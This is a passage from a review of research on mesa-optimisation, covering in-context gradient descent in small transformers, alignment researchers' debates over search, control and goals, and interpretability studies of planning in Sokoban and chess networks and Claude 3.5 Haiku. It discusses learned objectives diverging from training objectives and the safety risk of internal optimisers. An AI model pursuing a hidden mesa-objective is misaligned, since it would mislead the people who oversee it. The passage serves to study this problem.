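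### What researchers found inside small transformers

This construction shows what a layer could do with the right weights. To find out whether training produces those weights, von Oswald's team trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems, each with ten examples in ten dimensions. A trained layer reached the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions, including on inputs larger than those in training. Its weights also matched the construction, apart from rescalings that don't affect the output. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that a single linear attention layer can't do better than one step of gradient descent on such data.

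But the researchers had trained these models to do regression, whereas GPT-3 was only trained to predict the next token. The follow-up study, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), came closer to GPT-3's situation by training models to predict the next element of a sequence. Each element was a short list of numbers. To make a sequence, the researchers drew a random rotation, applied it repeatedly to a starting point, and added noise. Every sequence had a new rotation, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising any of them. In harder versions, the model saw only part of the underlying state (5 numbers out of 15), or a nonlinear function generated the sequence.

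The models ranged from a single linear attention layer to seven-layer transformers with GPT-2's design, including softmax. The single layer again implemented one step of gradient descent almost exactly, this time on the error of predicting each element from the one before it. In a six-layer linear model, the trained weights were so structured that replacing the 3,200 numbers in each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer) with just 16 barely reduced accuracy.

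The deeper models seemed to do something better than plain gradient descent. If one input varies between −10 and 10 and another between −0.1 and 0.1, no single step size suits both. Preconditioning solves this by rescaling the inputs, and with perfect rescaling one step of gradient descent reaches the best fit. The study showed how successive attention layers could do the rescaling, and linear probes found signs of it in the trained models. Both the rescaled inputs and the next element were easier to read off from later layers. The result for the next element is weak evidence, since any good predictor should be closer to the answer in its later layers, but the result for the rescaled inputs is a more specific sign of preconditioning. The error of three-layer and seven-layer transformers also fell with longer sequences almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm.

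An ordinary transformer receives one element at a time, so before it can fit a rule it has to pair each element with the one before it. The first layer did this by copying the previous element into each position. When the model could see only part of the state, it copied several previous elements, as the theory predicted. The same copying step occurs in induction heads, which are circuits known from real language models. An induction head finds an earlier passage similar to the present one, using softmax to pick out the closest match, and predicts that the same thing will follow. In the transformers tested, however, replacing softmax with linear attention in any one layer after the first made little difference when the elements were long enough. This suggests that the later layers were fitting a rule to the whole sequence rather than looking up the nearest match.

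The evidence is strongest for the single linear layer, where researchers can read the algorithm directly from the weights. It is less direct for the full transformers and weaker still for language. To test language, the team designed a "mesa-layer" that solves a regression problem exactly, and put it into small models trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Two-layer models with a mesa-layer did about as well as ordinary transformers, and four-layer models came close. This shows that a model built to optimise internally can predict text fairly well, but an ordinary transformer might do equally well by other means. The study calls the language results "not sufficient to make claims" about standard transformers and asks for more reverse engineering.

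### When training leads to gradient descent

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied when training produces such an algorithm, using one linear attention layer and a simpler version of the same task. They proved that training converges to a model that performs one step of gradient descent if the coordinates of a sequence's first element meet a certain condition, such as varying independently around zero. The proof assumes that the weights start in a special diagonal form, but simulations with ordinary random starting weights led to much the same structure.

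Even then, the resulting mesa-optimiser may be bad at its task. When the first element comes from a normal distribution, the model's predictions are on average only a fifth of the correct value, however much of the sequence it sees. In this task each coordinate keeps its size from one element to the next. With long sequences, the model therefore predicts the correct value multiplied by s·x², where x is the size of the coordinate and s is the learned step size. Large coordinates dominate the squared error, and training settles on

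s = E[x⁴] / E[x⁶] = 3σ⁴ / 15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²),

where E denotes an average over sequences and σ² is the variance of the starting values. Since x² is σ² on average, the multiplier averages 1/5. A coordinate of size σ comes out at a fifth of its true value and one of size 2σ at four fifths. If every non-zero coordinate has the same size, a single step size suits them all and the model predicts perfectly.

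If every sequence starts from a list of ones, training no longer leads to plain gradient descent, and simulations suggest that it finds a version with preconditioning instead. So even in a one-layer model, the algorithm depends on details of the data that have no obvious counterpart in text. Zheng and colleagues expected deeper models to overcome the failure that occurs when starting points are normally distributed, citing the earlier experiments in which several layers carried out several steps.

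### Tests on pretrained language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the boldest claim about real models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. They described in-context learning as "implicit finetuning", in which a GPT model computes something like gradients from the examples and applies them to itself. They also found that GPT models given examples in a prompt behaved similarly, in several respects, to models fine-tuned on the same kind of examples.

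Their theory starts from the fact that linear attention and a linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written as the same sum. One can therefore read any linear attention layer as a gradient step by calling its values "errors", even if they are not errors on anything the model should be learning. In the small regression models, the values were the errors of a fit, and the same would have to be shown for a language model. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) adds that real transformers use softmax, and that the constructions for regression assume an input and its output are already together in one token. The paper finds a similar correspondence for softmax attention, but with a more complicated model in place of the linear one.

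Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the idea mainly on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They prompted it with up to eight examples from four classification datasets, including one of news stories labelled by topic. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on the same examples and compared the outputs. In some copies they changed only part of one layer, in case in-context learning amounted to training a small model inside the large one.

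Fine-tuning and in-context learning gave different results. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one than between two prompts that differed only in the order of their examples. The prompted model was also more accurate in most settings. Fine-tuning on eight news stories gave 42 per cent accuracy, and it took 512 stories to reach 69 per cent, comparable to the model's accuracy with a few examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model may recognise the task and draw on what it already knows about it.

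They also argued from the order of the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, because it adds up their contributions, but LLaMA's answers changed when the researchers shuffled the examples. The answers changed more than those of models fine-tuned with two methods that do depend on order.

This rules out an exact match with ordinary batch gradient descent, but not with every similar algorithm. Because attention can't use later tokens, the first example is updated without information from the second. Suppose the second point in the worked example were (2, 5), so that no line through the origin fits both points. Two layers would then predict 5.70 with the points in one order and 5.64 in the other, even though each layer comes as close to a gradient step as it can. Von Oswald's team also noted in their 2023 study that stacking simple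 gradient steps in such a model gives a biased version of gradient descent.

Another objection was that the 2022 construction needs key and query weights that are more than 99.99 per cent zeros, while LLaMA's are mostly non-zero. This seems less convincing, because a network could do the same computation with nearly all its weights non-zero by storing the same information in different combinations of its activations.

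The comparison of outputs is therefore the best evidence against Dai and colleagues. It counts heavily against the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the model, but less against the possibility that LLaMA fits some small internal model. Shen and colleagues could test only a few candidates for such a model, since trying every subset of the weights would take too much computation. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents two explanations of in-context learning side by side: gradient descent, and Bayesian inference about which task the prompt comes from.

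The two explanations can both be true. For a straight line with normally distributed noise and a normally distributed prior, the most probable line is also the one that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. A network could arrive at it by gradient descent or by a direct formula. In the worked example, the formula for the best weight is

w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2²) = 2,

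which gives the right prediction of 6 without any intermediate steps. Shen and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Akyürek and co-workers in which only small transformers behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved like the exact solution. Von Oswald's team, by contrast, held that larger models still use gradient descent, with the inputs transformed first. If Akyürek's finding carried over to language models, scaling would make in-context learning more accurate but less like a search.

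### Search and control

Even if language models run gradient descent on their prompts, people disagree about whether this would make them mesa-optimisers under the 2019 definition, which requires a search and an explicit objective. One commenter on the 2022 results argued that it would not, because the trained layer computes one fixed function, the gradient of the squared error, and can't switch to a different loss without new weights. If the loss were the absolute error, for example, a point's distance from the line would not affect the size of the step, and the first step in the worked example would raise w by 0.3 instead of 1. The commenter thought that if an optimiser need not be able to change its objective, one can call any program an optimiser of whatever it happens to do.

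The person who posted the results found this persuasive but asked where to draw the line. A network might switch between three kinds of loss depending on the prompt, or a researcher might be able to make it switch by changing a single weight. It isn't obvious how much of a circuit can change before it counts as a different circuit.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, had already questioned the focus on search. His *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two processes that people call optimisation. A selection process evaluates candidates and keeps the best, while a control process steers towards a result as it goes, as a thermostat does. The 2019 definition covers only selection. Demski applied the distinction to trained models in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search, such as a planning algorithm, to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is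 any model that steers effectively towards an objective, whether by searching, reacting like a thermostat, or applying memorised actions.

Demski had two reasons for preferring the broader category. If two models are equally good at bringing about a bad result, then it makes no difference which of them searches. The boundary is also hard to draw, because methods of finding an answer lie on a continuum:

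- brute-force search through every possibility;
- search guided by heuristics;
- methods that exploit the structure of a problem but still repeat a step, such as Newton's method for solving equations;
- direct solutions, such as those found by calculus;
- decision trees;
- lookup tables.

Three layers of gradient descent would rank somewhere near Newton's method as a form of optimisation. They repeat a step that gets closer to the answer each time, but they never generate several lines and compare them. A network that used the direct formula would rank one place lower, even though its line would fit the data better.

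Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that "mesa-controller" would include any highly competent model, and suggested saying "competent policy" instead. Demski agreed that the definition needed narrowing, and proposed excluding models that are completely myopic. A system that only answers each question as well as it can isn't steering the world towards any outcome, even if its answers are wrong. Demski admitted not knowing exactly how to define "myopic" here, but a model that fits a line to its prompt and then forgets the line would probably be excluded.

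Demski also considered using explicit objectives, instead of search, as the test. A model that stores its goal separately from its knowledge of the world could become better at pursuing the wrong goal by learning more about the world. If a model has no such goal, there is little reason to expect its mistakes to favour the same outcome in different situations. This test seems more useful for safety, and the regression models don't pass it in any interesting sense. Their objective is built into how they combine the examples, so it can't be separated and paired with different knowledge.

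### Whether responding to observations is learning

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, had a more basic objection, about experiments in which researchers trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a series of bandit problems, where a player chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown odds. After they froze the weights, the network still improved over the course of each new problem. The researchers described this as the emergence of a separate learning algorithm, and in 2020 some people on an alignment forum took it as evidence that mesa-optimisation was likely.

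Shah thought they should have expected the result. Suppose one slot machine pays out 30 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and the player doesn't know which is which. The best strategy is to try both and then mostly play the one that has paid more. Any good strategy has to depend on past payouts, and reinforcement learning usually finds good strategies for bandit problems like this, so we should expect it to find one that does. Shah compared this to a network that plays the video game Pong, whose paddle movements depend on the ball's position. Nobody calls that learning, but the same dependence on observations seemed like a discovery in bandit problems because researchers have long studied "learning algorithms" for them.

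Shah did not mind the description "learning a learning algorithm", but objected that people were changing their minds because of a result that was bound to happen. Good behaviour also couldn't show whether the network was searching. If adapting quickly makes a system a mesa-optimiser, then any generally intelligent system trained this way is one by definition, and no experiment can make that conclusion more or less likely.

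A defender of the original interpretation pointed out that the researchers, most of whom had published on machine learning before, had presented the result as new. Shah was also puzzled by this, but noted that they were writing for neuroscientists. The defender then cited a similar OpenAI study, in which a network learned to find its way out of mazes, and found it hard to see how a network could do this without searching. Whether it searches is a question about how it chooses future actions, and the evidence from game-playing networks addresses that more directly.

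Demski replied to Shah that learning a task and learning to learn lie on a spectrum, with no obvious point where one becomes the other. He illustrated this with a program that predicts the weather. If rain always lasts exactly two days, the program can learn this as a fact. If a rainy day makes another one more likely, the program will seem to learn from a single example. If the pattern itself keeps changing, so that rain and sun alternate for a while, then come in long spells, then repeat every three days, the program has to work out the current pattern from recent days, and it begins to look like a general learning algorithm.

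Demski thought GPT-3's place on this spectrum was important for safety. Its training data limits what it can do more if it only recognises tasks it has already learned than if it can learn something new from a prompt. Nostalgebraist had argued that GPT-3 recognises when a prompt calls for arithmetic, rather than learning arithmetic from the examples. Shen and colleagues' results with LLaMA also give some support to recognition. The regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues suggest that whether a model learns something new from a prompt can also depend on how varied its training tasks are.

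Shah's objection applies fully to GPT-3's scores, which are evidence about behaviour. It is weaker against the experiments by von Oswald's team, who also examined the models' weights and activations. A model could have predicted rotating sequences by matching each element with a similar earlier one, but the internal evidence suggested that training had found a different algorithm. This isn't evidence of search in Shah's sense, because no part of the algorithm compares alternatives.

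### Whether a regression error is a goal

When the 2022 results appeared, one reader complained that a summary hadn't given enough prominence to the main result, that mesa-optimisers exist in practice. Another replied that most of the danger comes from an optimiser's goals. Gaining power is useful for many goals about the world, but it doesn't help to minimise (x² − 2)², which means finding the square root of 2. The person who had posted the results answered that the 2019 definition doesn't require goals about the world, and that if it did, gradient descent wouldn't count as an optimiser.

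Both readers are right, but about different claims. The first reader later explained that the results undermine some people's argument that a trained network is unlikely to contain any optimisation algorithm, because training would always find something simpler or more efficient. A single attention layer that carries out a gradient step is strong evidence against that as a general rule. It is not evidence against the view that training favours optimisers aimed only at accurate prediction over optimisers aimed at bringing about some outcome.

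In the worked example, only the slope of a line varies. An agent that wanted a low error could also change the two points or arrange to receive easier ones, but the layer cannot represent either option. The layer's objective also changes with every prompt. When von Oswald's team gave a transformer two regression tasks in a row, it could learn the second after the first.

The same study does contain a small example of a learned objective that doesn't fit a new task. The models had learned to predict every element from the one before. In a list of regression examples (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on), this works for predicting y₁ from x₁ but not x₂ from y₁, because x₂ is random. The models fitted both kinds of pair anyway, so their errors rose at first as they saw more examples, then fell. They did considerably better when the researchers placed a specially trained separator after each example. Language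 models sometimes show the same initial rise in errors.

As in the maze with red doors, this mesa-objective worked well in training but later led to mistakes. Here, the only result was worse predictions.

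## Whether chess and Sokoban networks learn to search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that an ordinary network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Researchers have since looked for search inside networks that play chess and Sokoban, a puzzle game. Both games have exact rules, and people have long written search programs for them, so the researchers had a fair idea of what to look for.

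### A Sokoban agent's plans

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) introduced a recurrent network that learned to play the game well from rewards alone, with no built-in search or model of what each move does. The paper deliberately judged planning by behaviour, such as how well the agent handled unfamiliar levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues later found, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), that extra computing time helps the agent, and that it learns to gain this time by pacing in cycles when a level is complicated.

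A large set of heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside an agent of this design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They had trained it on 250 million moves. The network has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board and keeps them from one pass to the next. Most of the computation mixes only neighbouring squares, so a plan has to spread across the board a little at a time.

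The team trained linear probes to predict, from the 32 numbers at a square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own steps. Each probe had only 160 weights, so it could hardly have computed the answers itself, and it did far better than a probe given the board itself as input. The predictions for a whole board, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

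As the agent computed, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, which closely resembles parallel bidirectional search. In some levels an obvious route appeared but turned out to be blocked, and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate.

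To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues made 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In half, the routes were ways to walk to the boxes, and in the other half they were ways to push a box to a target. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size instead.

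| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Box goes the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns gave uneven results, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so their exact averages mean little. The researchers also reapplied the "never" pattern at every step, which kept the short route blocked, but the arrows on the rest of the board still changed to form a plan for the long route. The network's representation of future moves therefore helps determine its current move.

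### How a plan grows and dies

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a different agent of the same design, which had trained for 2 billion steps. They could read its plans without probes. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, a map of one quantity across the board, and the three layers have 96 channels in all. In one channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent.

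The network forms a plan through the weights between its channels. Some weights start a short piece of route beside boxes and targets. Others extend each piece by a square, more strongly in a straight line than round a corner. Walls produce negative values, which stop a route from running through them. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

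The researchers followed this process in a 20-by-20 level. One piece of route grew backwards from the target until it reached a junction where it could continue straight up or turn. Because the route grows backwards, an upward stretch means the agent will later push the box down. The weights favour straight lines, so the route continued up, in the "push down" channel, until it met a wall. There it turned and ran along a row, in the "push right" channel, until it hit a second wall.

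This was a dead end. The second wall produced a negative value, and the weights that normally extend a route now carried that value back along the route, erasing it. At the junction, "push down" weakened and "push right" became the stronger of the two. A new piece of route grew along the other branch and joined the piece coming from the box.

When the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall. They tried the same change in similar situations across 512 levels. It prevented the pruning in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent in the channels for imminent moves, where negative values also have other functions.

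The account also explains why the agent can fail on boards much larger than those used in training: a long route fades before it reaches its destination. Strengthening the weights that maintain and extend routes lets the agent solve some of these levels, although too much strengthening makes the plans chaotic. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network switches between boxes, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan.

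### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The network gives each legal move in a position a probability, and the search uses these probabilities to decide which lines to explore. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and with a single forward pass it plays well enough for a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. In a forum post of the same name, Jenner recalled being fairly sure that such a strong network had to be doing something like search.

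The team started from 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, to exclude puzzles that simple heuristics could solve. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The team counts both players' moves, so the rook move is the third.

If Leela chooses the knight move because of the rook move, information about h4 should affect its choice. The researchers tested this by activation patching, replacing some of Leela's activations with those from a second position that differed in one small detail, such as an extra piece. They picked details that changed Leela's answer but made little difference to the weaker network. Across all the puzzles, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average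 in layer 10, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential square with no obvious role in the puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one of its attention weights to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information about what it could do after the third move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. A probe identified the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

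Together these results show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. That is internal planning, but it doesn't yet establish search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares that line with alternatives. In AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner said the team had hoped to find a clear search tree and had to settle for "something much broader".

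A reply, *Evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural network*, argued that Leela may only have learned patterns that span several moves. Leela could then recognise, without trying out the move, that a rook will be able to reach h4. The post tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems with one winning move, which are unlike the games it was trained on. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half. Longer mates should have been harder if it was calculating ahead, but it solved them more often than shorter ones. It estimated White's winning chances at about 40 per cent for the mates it solved and 30 per cent for those it missed, whereas a player who had seen a forced mate would be certain of winning.

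Jenner replied that these problems were probably so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck, and that the original study had filtered its puzzles to avoid this. Jenner also agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. The sceptic accepted that the results would fit a mixture of look-ahead and stored knowledge. The results do seem to rule out that Leela reliably calculates mates to the end, though nobody had shown that it did.

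Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the squares of these moves also affected the first move, but the probes became much less accurate with distance, and for the seventh move they were only somewhat better than on a random network. Some heads seem to serve at several distances. They respond much more to how squares repeat in a sequence, for instance when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, than to how far ahead the sequence lies. Cruz could not determine whether this is a general routine for looking ahead or a very flexible pattern.

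Cruz also tested the comparison that Jenner's team had left open, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is the best evidence that Leela weighs alternatives by what comes later, although two lines make a very small search tree. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traced the computation behind several candidate moves in a newer Leela network and found that the network handles them largely in parallel. A conventional search program would follow one line, return to the starting position and try the next, but a transformer's fixed number of layers leaves few sequential steps for that.

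### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) used the logit lens on Leela to see which move each layer ranked highest. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move highest but the final output did not. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the same basic filters.

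Leela still seemed to look ahead in these failures. The earlier tests gave the same pattern of results, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the failures, and in 68.3 per cent Leela replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers were favouring safe play. Using the scoring terms of an older chess program, they found that late layers gave more weight to guarding the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

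They then altered the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it newly solved 519 but failed 129 that it had solved before. A preference for safety was therefore probably a main cause of the failures, though the study doesn't explain how the network implements it.

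Training on these positions would have taught Leela to favour the right moves over the quiet ones. Leela learns to copy the results of a tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on each position, it devoted an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits to the right move. Leela's preference for quiet moves therefore comes from what it learned from other positions, where caution usually works better. The last layer, which does much of the overriding, also makes Leela a far better player. In a tournament between the layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without its last layer 1670.

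Lin and colleagues found something similar in the newer network. In one position White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but Leela gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and another capture 35.8 per cent. They traced the checkmating move's lower probability to features that put too much weight on defence.

Finding a search inside a possible mesa-optimiser therefore wouldn't be enough to predict its behaviour, because other parts of the network can override the search. People who studied only the outputs might conclude that the model doesn't search, but a change in circumstances, or a small intervention like the one on Leela, could bring out the hidden ability.

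### Judging the networks by the 2019 definition

The Sokoban agent can reasonably be said to search, because it keeps several possible routes active at once, abandons those that lead nowhere and selects among the rest. It has also learned part of a model of the game, since the weights that extend a route encode where each push would take a box. It doesn't list complete plans and score them one by one, but many hand-written search programs don't either.

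Leela is harder to classify because it represents future moves and at least sometimes compares two lines of play, but researchers have not found the procedure that generates and compares them. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that search in networks like this would look like a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities, and that it would improve gradually as models became more powerful. That describes the evidence from Leela quite well. If the description is right, it makes more sense to ask how much of a network's skill comes from search than whether the network is a searcher.

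The definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their agent has one, and that it shows agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They interpret the values in the plan channels as a learned measure of how good each route is. Targets anchor positive values, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network picks the route with the higher values.

This measure differs from the reward used in training. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so it should prefer short routes, and it usually seems to. But the researchers found that nothing in the channels records a route's length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect to the target first. To show this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each lacking its last two squares. The network chose the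 longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares instead of two, the network chose the shorter one.

This is a small, harmless example of a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective. It also shows why the behavioural objective can mislead, since an observer would naturally infer that the agent cares about distance. Whether the objective is explicit enough is a matter of judgement, because the same numbers represent both the plan and its score. *Pacing outside the box*, from FAR AI, the organisation behind this work, called the agent a mesa-optimiser but said it was not clear that the agent would behave as a utility maximiser, a system that consistently acts to get as much as possible of one thing.

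Leela's network estimates its winning chances through a separate output, which is a plausible objective for any search inside it. Sandmann and colleagues had the network evaluate the positions after the right move and after the move it had chosen, and in 97.0 per cent of the failures it rated the right move higher. Although those estimates came from separate forward passes and weren't available when Leela chose, they show that the network doesn't always choose the move its own evaluation would favour.

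A search that could serve a different goal would be more worrying than one tied to a single task. The Sokoban agent can pursue targets anywhere on the board, including in levels with more boxes than it trained on, so its search takes the destination as an input. But it uses every destination in the same way. When Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route, it still put the boxes on the targets. A better test would be to change only the weights that recognise targets, so that they responded to another feature, such as corners. If the agent then planned routes to the corners, its search would be separable from its goal.

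The sceptic in the Leela debate proposed a similar test using helpmates, chess problems in which both players cooperate to checkmate one of them. A network with a general look-ahead routine should learn these quickly, since only the opponent's aim has changed, while patterns learned from competitive games would be much less useful. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but thought most of the advantage would come from something closer to pattern recognition. If that's right, little of what Leela has learned would work as general search when the goal changes.

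### What training managed to build

One argument against mesa-optimisers was that gradient descent might never build a search algorithm, because the parts are useless on their own. The Sokoban results weaken this argument considerably. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, the competition between directions was absent for the first 10 million steps and fully formed by 19 million, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. Four more agents, trained from different random starts, developed similar plan channels and extension weights. Bush and colleagues found that their agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the time its internal plans became accurate.

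The parts may have been useful early because the agent can use even a short piece of route to decide which way to push a nearby box. The design also helps because the same weights act on every square and in every pass. Once training has found how to extend a route by one square, the network can repeat that step all over the board. Hubinger and colleagues had expected recurrence and stored information to favour mesa-optimisers for this sort of reason. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that a recurrent Sokoban agent with two layers starts with less complete plans than one with four, but catches up over the next few moves by continuing the computation.

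Leela shows that a transformer can acquire some look-ahead without recurrence. But its training data came from a real tree search that had already found good moves, so the look-ahead didn't arise entirely on its own. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training can lead a transformer to learn an algorithm for searching graphs, which are networks of points and links. With k layers, the algorithm looks 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. The proof relies on carefully chosen examples of written reasoning, so it doesn't show that training on ordinary text would produce the same algorithm.

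### From games to language models

These experiments show that gradient descent can produce internal planning without anyone designing it, and that in Sokoban this planning deserves to be called search. They also suggest that size is not the main obstacle to learning to plan, since Leela's network has 109 million parameters and GPT-3 has about 1,600 times as many. Both game networks were trained to favour moves with good consequences, either through reward or by copying a search, which supports the view that training for outcomes matters more than scale.

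It is much less clear that text prediction would have the same effect. A game has one goal and a small set of rules, and the value of almost every move depends on later ones. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and that they can draw no immediate conclusions about language models from their results. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that even in Sokoban, transformers may learn a different algorithm from the one their recurrent agent learned. Neither game network provides evidence of an objective that persists across tasks, since each has only one task.

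Unlike the game networks, language models can write out their look-ahead, but the writing may not reflect how they choose moves. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning to play noughts and crosses. Their reasoning contained explicit plans, such as playing one square to force the opponent to block another. But in one case the model wrote that only one square was empty when six were, and still chose the best move. The paper takes this as a sign that the model relied on features of the prompt rather than an internal search of the real position. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the trees of moves that language models considered in writing, and found that their planning was short-sighted, whereas human experts' skill comes mainly from searching deeper.

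## Whether language models plan ahead internally, and more so as they grow

Maxwell's 2020 argument for lookahead used a rhyming poem, and rhyme has since become the usual test of planning inside language models. The first line of a couplet narrows down which words can end the second before the model starts writing that line, so researchers know what to look for in the activations and where in the text to look.

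### A rhyme word before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity linked to both "rabbit" and "habit" was already present at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to write a sensible line and choose a rhyme only at the last word.

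They identified this activity with a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce part of a model's computation with very many units, few of which are active at once. Each unit, called a feature, tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. When a line ended in "grab it", features for the rhyme sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and these later made the model more likely to end the next line with "rabbit".

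When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The wording before the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like", through features for comparisons, which set up "like a starving rabbit". In another test, the team suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" found in a different poem. This changed the last word only when done at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. A couplet about moonlight, for example, ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

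Changing the representation of a future word changed the words before it, which is good evidence of internal planning. It is less clear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their transcoder missed some plans. Their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among those successes. They studied only one model, so they couldn't tell whether planning depends on size.

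### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied size directly. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that meets two conditions:

- forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word, later than the next token;
- backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

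A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing this representation may stop it from naming the city. This is forward planning but not backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

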